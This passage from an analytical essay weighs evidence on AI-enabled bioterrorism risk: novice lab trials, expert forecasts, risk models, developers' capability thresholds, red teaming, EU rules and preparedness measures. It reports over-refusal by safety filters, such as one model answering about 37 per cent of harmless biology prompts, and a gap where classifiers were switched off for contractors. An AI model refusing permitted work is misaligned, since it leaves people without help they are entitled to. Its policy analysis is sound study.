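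Aum's failure is probably the most informative part of this record, since it shows that biological weapons were a poor investment for a group that wanted to kill strangers. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, more than sixty times what al-Qaeda spent on the September 11 attacks.

Amodei thinks these attackers did not use contagious agents because they could not make or obtain them. According to Righetti, specialists also most often cite technical difficulty to explain why nobody has started an epidemic. But most killers may not want an epidemic, which would leave much the same record. Whether they lacked the ability or the motive matters because AI could supply the ability much more easily. Nobody can tell from the record which was missing, because there have been so few attempts.

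The record also yields no rate for AI-assisted attacks. The total number of biological attacks is small, and most were the work of states, organised groups and specialists who had no chatbots. If only epidemics started with AI's help are counted, the number is zero in the roughly four years since chatbots came into wide use. By the earlier calculation for empty records, four empty years are consistent with a yearly chance of up to 53 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. Today's chatbots are also so much more capable than those of four years ago that the four years hardly belong in one class.

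### 153 novices in a laboratory

Researchers can test parts of the second and third links without waiting for an attack. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks in summer 2025 in a fully equipped Massachusetts laboratory, working on tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the work or which supplies to choose.

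This was an enactment in Collier's sense, but one with a control group, so the researchers could also count successes and compare two rates.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6 per cent, this interval is consistent with AI cutting success to under 2 per cent or raising it to about 17 per cent. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With only nine successes in total, the trial had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

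Some of the other results suggest a moderate benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent of people grew human cells to the required standard, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they decided on afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated the benefit for a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

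A month before these results came out, Amodei wrote that, by Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, though Anthropic's figure was not for this set of tasks.

Five of the 76 beginners who worked without AI succeeded. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn biosecurity specialists against relying too heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only through practice, as a barrier. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The five successes modestly support their argument about what people can already do, but don't show what AI adds.

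Even a very precise result would have covered only part of the chain. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they split the work into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks without attracting attention, but could also take longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the trial did not allow. Righetti, who helped to run the trial, writes in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world. The trial also cannot be used to estimate how often attacks would happen, because it began with 153 people who had already agreed to try the work.

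### Unskilled hands or bad advice

AI models of the same generation helped novices far more on problems that require only a computer than at the laboratory bench, where there was no clear gain. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the eight problem sets also had results from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The study had only 57 participants, and a few of them found some of the questions online.

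One explanation is that text cannot teach people to use their hands. This fits with the ratings from Hong and colleagues' study, where both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found another explanation, which is that the AI models had often given bad advice. Manual work explained fewer of the failures than Hong and colleagues' count had suggested. On one of the core tasks, they had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) finished. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) finished.

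If the 31 people who used the wrong materials or method had used the right ones and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 people in the AI group would have finished the task instead of 12. This is a generous estimate, since the people who chose correctly were probably more capable to begin with. But Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 trial is a poor guide to what the same novices could do now.

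It is harder to say how much better they would do, because a researcher can check a new model's advice against old transcripts but can't watch a novice try to follow it. In October 2026 the UVA School of Data Science announced in *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* that Stephen Turner and colleagues would study how well AI models' test scores track real laboratory ability. Four new leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running, and Righetti would like a large trial about every six months.

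### Asking experts about an epidemic

Trials leave out motive, release and spread. To include these, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in forecasting tournaments for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

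The median expert said 0.3 per cent. The researchers then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. It was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also kept their models closed and well guarded and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

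These answers are somewhat inconsistent. An AI that enables half of all non-experts to make influenza seems much closer to causing an epidemic than one that does well on a written test, yet the experts' median estimate was slightly lower for it. The difference is small, and medians from 46 people are noisy, but it suggests that the experts were expressing general alarm and that their exact figures are not very informative.

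Most of the participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts' answers then seemed to imply a risk of 1.5 per cent. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the same institute, of 77 experts and forecasters, which asked about a slightly broader event that included accidental releases. The o3 result was already public, but the median estimate was still 0.3 per cent. The respondents were not the same group, and some may not have heard about o3. A test score may also seem less frightening once an AI has achieved it and nothing terrible has followed. In either case, experts' answers about a hypothetical AI do not reliably predict what experts will think once such an AI exists.

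Nobody can check these probabilities against events in any reasonable time. If the yearly risk were 0.3 per cent, there would be a 97 per cent chance of ten years without such an epidemic, and if it were 1.5 per cent, the chance would be 86 per cent. Respondents to the later survey also disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

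### Two mistakes in opposite directions

Forecasts about AI are easier to check, and they have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most, but still predicted that AI would score only 32 per cent on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94 per cent by September.

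The early arrival of o3's virology score suggests that the forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic may also be too low. But Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 respondents to predict the results of the laboratory trial before anyone knew them, and those predictions were too high.

| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
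| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters, who did worst in Todd's comparison, came closest here. This may be because they tend to expect little to change, which makes their forecasts more accurate when little does change but less accurate when a technology is advancing quickly. Similarly, Todd's article reports that most forecasters underestimated how well AI could do on tests but were right that it would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

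So the forecasters seem to have underestimated the AI models and overestimated how much a beginner could get out of them. Todd's finding is a good reason to expect the second link to strengthen sooner than most forecasters say. It is a much weaker reason to raise the estimated chance of an epidemic, because Todd scored predictions about ability and revenue, and an epidemic also depends on what people want and how a disease spreads.

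Parry and colleagues surveyed their respondents again after the trial, and 65 replied. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The respondents also predicted that in a repeat of the trial with newer models, 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. Those figures may well be too low, because the 2026 models have already stopped making some of the mistakes that held people back.

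### Multiplying the links

Righetti's model in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates expected deaths per year from epidemics started by attackers who act alone or in groups of up to five. It defines an epidemic as one that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies the number of people in the relevant population by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release causes an epidemic. It then multiplies the result by the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

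Righetti considers a future in which AI has enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and can also help people plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from its present 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers gave their own estimates, with similar medians. The table compares these estimates with the surveys.

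| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance without further AI progress | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues' experts | People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.5%, if AI matches top virologists on a test |
| Parry and colleagues' respondents | People cause an outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7%, if AI raises novices' success from 5% to 25% |
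| Righetti | A lone attacker or tiny group causes an epidemic that kills over 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The model is useful mainly because readers can see where its result comes from. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could already make a virus without anyone stopping them, and that about 981,000 could with AI's help. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises by less, because most of the newly capable people are much less likely to try than biologists are. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the share of capable science graduates and members of the general public who try in a given year. Without that doubling, the yearly risk with AI's help would be roughly 0.6 per cent instead of 1.0. Both risks depend heavily on the shares who would try, which Righetti puts at far fewer than one in a million each year.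 If the true shares are a tenth as large, the risks fall to 0.015 per cent without AI's help and 0.1 per cent with it. AI still makes an epidemic about seven times as likely, but the risk with its help is now below Righetti's original estimate of the risk without it. The ratio is therefore more reliable than either probability, much as the city in the power-cut example could rank its generators without knowing what to spend.

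The ratio depends in turn on the assumed doubling and, even more, on the assumed 10-point gain in laboratory skill. The 2025 trial found no gain on tasks easier than making influenza, though the upper end of its interval just about allows a gain of that size. Another trial could show whether the 2026 models produce such a gain.

Righetti's figures for motive are also at odds with Amodei's view that people with the skill to release a plague are unusually unlikely to want to. Righetti assumes that a biologist with a doctorate and laboratory skills is about ten times as likely as a capable science graduate to try to make a virus, and still five times as likely once AI can help. Both could be right, because a biologist may be less likely to turn violent but much more likely to think of a virus as the weapon. If science graduates and the general public were as likely to try as the biologists,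 Righetti's estimate for a world with AI help would be several times higher. Neither of them can settle this by counting cases, because nobody has a list of lone attackers who built a virus.

Righetti's model has the same problem that the National Research Council committee found in the American government's bioterrorism assessment, because it takes the attacker's choice as an input. Righetti acknowledges the uncertainty, giving a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent for the risk with AI help. The lower end of that range equals the central estimate without AI help.

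### When a scenario passes for evidence

Peppin and colleagues' complaint about speculation still applies. An expert imagines an AI that does not yet exist and gives a probability, and a modeller multiplies several such judgements together to get an estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year. Someone who hears that number in a speech could easily mistake it for a measurement, as many people did with the results of Senator Lugar's poll.

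The rough agreement between the estimates in the table can also mislead. Righetti wrote the model, co-wrote the first survey and helped to run the trial, and the model's reviewers gave their figures while reviewing Righetti's analysis. This isn't improper, and Righetti publicised a trial result that led people to lower their estimates of the risk. But by Ord and colleagues' reasoning about independent arguments, four estimates that share people and assumptions are much weaker evidence than four independent ones.

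Sceptics who point to the lack of precedent for AI-enabled pandemics are also making an assumption, that attackers will remain as incapable as they were. Aum's failure shows what a rich cult could not do in the 1990s, but it is much weaker evidence about what a science graduate could do with a good AI tutor in 2026. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that governments should build defences before anyone demonstrates that AI-enabled bioweapons work, citing scientists' recent use of AI to produce new viruses. Those scientists were trained, so the example is better evidence about what AI can add to expert skill than about what it could do for Amodei's disturbed loner.

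However, this reply only removes a reason to think the risk is low, and does not show that it is high. Evidence of high risk has to come from testing the links that have changed. Such tests are affordable, since the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million.

Parry and colleagues' respondents also said in advance how future results would change their estimates, which gives sceptics and worriers specific figures to argue about. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, their median estimate of the yearly risk would roughly double, to 0.7 per cent. Even if half of the participants succeeded, it would reach only 1.3 per cent. The respondents evidently thought that most of the remaining uncertainty was about factors outside the laboratory, which a trial of novices cannot measure.

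## Which measures against AI-enabled pandemics follow each rationality

Companies and governments have acted against AI-enabled pandemics without waiting for better estimates of the danger. AI developers block some questions about biology, and the European Union requires them to assess the risks of their most capable models. Sellers of synthetic DNA check who is ordering what, and health agencies buy masks and look for new pathogens in sewage. These measures differ in when they act and what someone must know to justify them. Collier and Lakoff developed their concepts mainly by studying bombs, storms and epidemics, so sorting AI measures this way is an inference from their work, not their own classification.

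### One threshold from test to safeguard

Anthropic has said it will apply stronger safeguards to AI models that reach either of two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the world's few leading specialists to develop a new type of weapon.

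In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the long report that accompanied the model's release, Anthropic describes each stage of its decision about CB-1:

1. Experts and non-experts tried to plan attacks with a version of the model that had no safeguards, which is called red teaming. Anthropic also ran automated tests and fixed a "notable" score for each. On two long virology tasks the notable score was 0.80, and the model got 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions that included images, experts averaged 0.22 and the model got 0.58.
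2. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model had reached CB-1, and "conservatively" treated it as though it had.
3. It applied classifiers, which are programs that check conversations as they happen and can block them. It also limited exemptions to approved users, rewarded people who reported ways round the filters, and guarded the model against theft.
4. It judged the remaining risk of catastrophe to be "low, but still not negligible".

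The tests resemble a sentinel device because they warn of a danger before anyone knows its size. A high virology score suggests that the model could help an attacker, but it doesn't show how many attackers there are or how far the help would get them. But a miner's canary responds to something that is already happening, while the tests are enactments in which biologists play the attackers.

Anthropic's decision is less like a trigger than WHO's move to Phase 6 in 2009. WHO acted because the influenza virus had met a written condition, whereas Anthropic applied its safeguards without settling whether the model had met the condition for CB-1. It had done much the same in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of that model's *System card*, Anthropic used stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help. This is precaution, since the company acted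 on a possible harm before it had proof. David Mathews reasoned similarly about swine influenza in 1976, when he decided that an unknown probability was enough to act on.

A false alarm from an AI model's safety filter does less damage than the one in 1976, because the company can loosen the filter afterwards, whereas the vaccinations could not be undone. When users of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic sold to the general public, asked ordinary health questions, the system sometimes switched them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut these switches by about 85 per cent in the company's tests.

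Safeguards still block many harmless requests. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers, using 542 prompts that specialists wrote. One Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts until early November, when the figure rose to 57 per cent. Some of these prompts were deliberately close to the boundary with harmful ones, so ordinary users probably met fewer refusals, but a biologist working in that area would have met many.

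Safeguards can also fail because nobody has switched them on. Constantin reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the classifiers did not cover the company's contractors for eleven months. A contractor is presumably much less likely than a stranger to be planning an attack. But testing the model could not have revealed this gap, because it lay in how Anthropic ran the filters. The company disclosed the gap in August 2026 and downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

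Other critics think safety assessments are too reassuring. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessors use inadequate benchmarks and rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult chemistry, though growing a virus takes different skills. The criticism hardly affects the decision on CB-1, because Anthropic assumed that its model could help amateurs. It matters more for CB-2, where the decision depends on what the models still do badly.

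### The higher threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it gave the model wider biological safeguards than weaker models had, even though Mythos 5 had crossed no new threshold. In September the company also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and again used the wider safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

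Anthropic made some of its most important decisions between the two thresholds, where its policy gave outsiders little idea what to expect. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes adding warning levels based on which obstacles AI has removed for an attacker. This would make the system more like the alert phases in which WHO told governments to do more at each step. Adopting the wider safeguards was sensible, but published levels would have let outsiders check whether Anthropic was obliged to do so.

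On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. The company judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams used it on a problem about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

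- Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports without it. The figure for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4 days.
- No report, with this model or any earlier one, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of these system cards, agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what score would have changed it. The card for Mythos 5.1 shows why this is hard to answer. Anthropic had set notable scores in advance for two automated tests relevant to CB-2, and the model beat the lower benchmark on the first and the only benchmark on the second. On the first test, which involved designing RNA sequences, it outperformed three-quarters of 57 human specialists. Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model had not crossed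 CB-2, because it rarely produced new ideas, made overly optimistic plans, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The decision therefore depended on a judgement for which Anthropic had set no conditions in advance, rather than on the preset scores.

Anthropic can reply that it always described those scores as necessary but insufficient. A rigid formula can also work badly, as the pandemic bonds did. But a company that relies on judgement asks for the same trust as WHO's Emergency Committee, so it needs outside checks. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, concludes that most of the case against CB-2 rested on the model's failures in expert and non-expert red teaming. Anthropic ran most of that model's evaluations itself.

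Anthropic can also change the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, records that CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy. The new definition appears in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, only weeks before the difficult decision about Mythos 5. The new wording sounds harder to meet, and critics could easily be suspicious of it, as they were when WHO dropped severity from its pandemic guidance shortly before the 2009 outbreak. But Anthropic widened the safeguards on Mythos 5 anyway, so the change seems to have made less practical difference than its timing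 might suggest.

Mowshowitz's main doubt would remain even if the threshold never moved. He expects that one day somebody will find a way round the weaknesses of these models, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Red teaming measures what a few people managed to do with a model in a limited time. Anthropic acknowledges that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model. Someone could find a better way to use the model months after its release, without any change to the model.

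Suppose that 20 teams try to produce a workable plan and none succeeds. If 14 per cent of such teams could succeed, all 20 would still fail about 5 per cent of the time. That result is good evidence that most teams would fail, but it cannot rule out that one team in a hundred would succeed. An attacker needs only one successful team, and that team may have much longer than 16 hours.

### Precaution under the name of preparedness

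OpenAI calls its safety policy the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version sets two levels of ability in biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known threat. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

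These rules count as precaution under Ben Anderson's definitions because they try to prevent the harm. Preparedness in Collier and Lakoff's sense would deal with what happens after a release, such as whether hospitals have enough beds and waterworks have enough healthy staff. OpenAI's decisions also look precautionary. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

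The name makes sense if the event is the arrival of a more capable model. OpenAI expects one, doesn't know exactly when it will come, and decides beforehand how to respond. As with the culling of birds, the classification depends on which event is considered. The name doesn't mean that OpenAI has plans for coping with an epidemic.

Developers also monitor released models for misuse. This is a sentinel device in a stricter sense than a capability test, because it detects what real people do. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reports that unnamed people had tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request concerned making a virus more harmful.

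Such records could eventually help with the weakest part of the forecasts, which is Righetti's guess at the share of capable people who would try to make a virus in a given year. A developer with many millions of users can look for some of those attempts. The count would still need careful interpretation, because a vaccine researcher may ask the same question as a terrorist, and a cautious terrorist may use another company's model. Across all kinds of misuse, Anthropic found only one case involving its strongest models, either because the safeguards kept attackers away or because those models had not been on sale for long.

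### A legal duty to estimate

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as an insurer would, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it undertake to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and to estimate how probable each harm is and how severe it would be.

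A developer has no base rate from which to make such an estimate, but the code doesn't ask for one. It allows a developer to express the result in numbers or in words, so that "unlikely" combined with "high impact" can be an acceptable answer. A developer can reach this answer in four steps:

1. Describe the ways in which the model could contribute to an attack, much as an analyst draws an event tree.
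2. Test the model on the steps it might make easier.
3. Combine the test results with expert judgement and other evidence, such as reports of misuse, to estimate probability and severity.
4. Compare the result with levels of risk that the developer has defined in advance, and decide whether it is acceptable.

Anthropic uses the same two thresholds for this purpose. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its way of meeting both the EU code and a Californian law on advanced AI, has tiers that correspond to CB-1 and CB-2. The law requires a risk assessment, which the company bases mainly on enactments. The budget offices Collier describes also relied on enactments when they used modelled attacks to allocate money.

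This arrangement is useful because a developer has to write down how it thinks an attack could happen, and an official can object if a route is missing. But a verbal estimate of risk can hide large differences in expected deaths. Suppose an epidemic would kill ten million people and a developer calls the yearly risk "low". The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year if "low" means 1 in 1,000, but only ten if it means 1 in a million. A regulator might reasonably demand expensive safeguards in the first case and none in the second.

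Developers may object that a single number would seem more precise than it is, and the wide disagreement among Parry and colleagues' respondents supports this objection. They could instead state a range, or the probability at which their decision would change. Neustadt and Fineberg's argument for asking experts for numbers also applies to developers, because two companies that both write "low" may never discover that they disagree.

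### Measures that work whatever the cause

Preparedness measures in the strict sense deal with the epidemic itself, largely regardless of who or what started it. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sewage sample and look for anything new or becoming more common, without needing a list of pathogens. Hospitals and power companies can store reusable masks for essential staff. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, compared with about eleven months for the first COVID-19 vaccines.

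None of these measures requires an estimate of what AI adds to the danger. Suppose a surveillance system detects a new virus once it has infected 1,000 people in a city, and infections double every four days. A system ten times as sensitive would detect it at 100 infections, about 13 days earlier, whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or someone who made it with the help of AI.

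Planners can even justify some of this spending by ordinary actuarial reasoning, without considering AI. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 and the COVID-19 pandemic make five in 108 years, or more than 4 per cent a year. If a country buys reusable masks for ten million essential workers at $30 each, and the masks last ten years, they cost $30 million a year. For a government willing to pay $5 million to prevent a death, the purchase is justified if the masks save an average of six lives a year, or about 130 in each pandemic. Masks for ten million people could plausibly save that many.

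The value of measures closer to the source depends much more on how much AI adds to the risk. The table assumes that each year there is a 0.2 per cent chance of people deliberately starting a pandemic without AI and a 4 per cent chance of a pandemic from other causes. It also assumes that AI adds either 0.02 or 2 percentage points, and that every pandemic is equally deadly.

| Measure | Pandemics it could help with | Yearly chance if AI adds 0.02 points | Yearly chance if AI adds 2 points | Increase in value |
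|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, surveillance, rapid vaccines | All | 4.22% | 6.2% | 1.5 times |
| Checks on DNA orders | Deliberate ones | 0.22% | 2.2% | 10 times |
| Filters on AI models | Those that AI makes possible | 0.02% | 2% | 100 times |

Two officials whose estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of 100 can still agree on the value of masks to within a factor of 1.5. They will disagree much more about the value of screening DNA orders, and they will hardly be able to discuss AI filters until they settle their disagreement about the risk.

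Sellers who screen DNA orders compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check that the customer is legitimate. There was reason to do this before chatbots, because a trained biologist could already misuse synthetic DNA. AI makes screening more valuable if it enables new attackers who have to order DNA, but it could also help them get past the checks. Anthropic tests whether its models could help in this way, and Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. The company doubts that this score is a good indication of whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop the test.

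The case for filters depends on even more assumptions. Suppose that filters cost users $500 million a year in lost time and refused questions, and that a typical epidemic would kill 100,000 people. If preventing a death is worth $5 million, the filters would have to lower the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points to justify their cost. After the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues' median respondent put the total chance of an epidemic caused by people, with or without AI, at 0.2 per cent, so the filters would have to halve it. If the epidemic killed ten million people, lowering the chance by 0.001 percentage points would be enough. Developers who apply filters under either set of assumptions are practising precaution, and they need at least a rough idea of AI's contribution to the risk to know how much precaution to take.

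AI still matters to preparedness because it affects which scenario planners choose. A model that crossed CB-1 would mostly make known pathogens available to more people, so stored vaccines might work. A model that crossed CB-2 could help a team design a pathogen those vaccines don't cover, which would be a reason to spend more on masks and general surveillance. An attacker could also release a pathogen in several cities or strike again after the first outbreak. A new version of Crimson Contagion would have to include these possibilities. States would presumably have the same trouble requesting ventilators in all of them.

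Anthropic included a small exercise of this kind in its tests of Mythos 5.1. In the scenario, someone had engineered a crop-attacking fungus to resist an RNA-based treatment. Five teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to make crops resistant to the fungus. The two teams with experts in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell them apart from the other three, and the best of those three beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

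The result suggests that a country with few plant pathologists could get useful help from other biologists who had a good AI model. The evidence is thin, because there were only five teams, and the experts noticed a problem with combining certain resistance genes that the model had missed. The teams also had to produce only a research plan. They didn't have to decide who would compensate farmers or which agency was in charge, the sort of question that caused most of the trouble in Crimson Contagion. The exercise that Carpenter and colleagues want for AI catastrophes would be more useful to a government if it included those decisions.

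Precaution and preparedness can also conflict. A filter that stops a terrorist from learning about a pathogen may also stop a vaccine researcher. Anthropic gives approved biologists the version with looser safeguards, which seems reasonable for established laboratories. This is less helpful to a provincial hospital that suddenly faces an unfamiliar disease and has never applied for access.

### Who can change the source of the threat

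The civil defence planners Collier and Lakoff describe could not reduce the number of Soviet bombs, and influenza planners cannot stop the virus from mutating, so it made sense for both to take the threat as given and work on hospitals, stockpiles and warnings. An AI developer can reduce the threat itself, because its own decisions help to create it. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, restrict who uses the model, or delay its release.

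For this reason, vital systems security fits AI less well than it fits influenza. A government that focused on masks and vaccines might halve the deaths in every epidemic, but AI would cancel the gain if it doubled the number of epidemics. Officials could then respond to each failure with more exercises and larger stockpiles, as Lakoff says they tend to do, and never ask whether a company should have released the model. Beck's account of manufactured uncertainties fits better here because it concerns dangers that come from human decisions, so people can argue about how to prevent them.

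Even so, no single developer controls every capable model. If five companies sell equally capable models and four of them have excellent filters, an attacker who tries all five will find the one that doesn't. Woo described terrorists switching from guarded buildings to unguarded ones in the same way. A company that publishes a model for download also cannot recall the copies. The less certain governments are that every capable developer will restrict its models, the stronger the case for masks and surveillance, which work even if a developer fails to do so.

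Some critics object to talking about thresholds at all. Wakefield (2026), in *Frontier Panic*, argues that AI companies have turned their most advanced models into objects of fear, "governable only through the specialized expertise of AI labs and safety organizations". Wakefield, a geographer who has studied climate resilience, thinks this repeats the 2010s, when experts imagined drowned cities and then claimed the authority to prevent the catastrophe. She fears that a technology people could experiment with freely will become a closed corporate service. She also notes that the label "frontier model" marks a system as important to national power, which gives governments a reason to take control of it. The dispute over syndromic surveillance lends this worry some support, since security planners wanted the surveillance to suit their own needs.

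Companies do have an interest in alarming claims, which can advertise how powerful a product is and encourage rules that large companies find easier to follow than small ones. WDBO mentions that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when the company published its report on misuse, and that an Anthropic researcher had resigned two days earlier because he thought AI companies were not acting responsibly.

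But the same interests can lead a company to understate a danger. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed CB-2, it would presumably have to restrict the model further and might lose customers. Its commercial interest therefore doesn't show whether its thresholds are too strict or too lax. Wakefield's argument also explains how people came to fear these models without showing that the fear is wrong. And the people who would catch an engineered disease have not agreed to take part in anyone's experiment.

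Her point about expertise is harder to dismiss. Outside researchers ran the 2025 laboratory trial, so companies are not the only ones who can test what AI adds. But they control access to the versions without safeguards and decide which results to publish. A health agency can buy masks on its own, but it cannot check a verdict on CB-2 unless the company gives it access.
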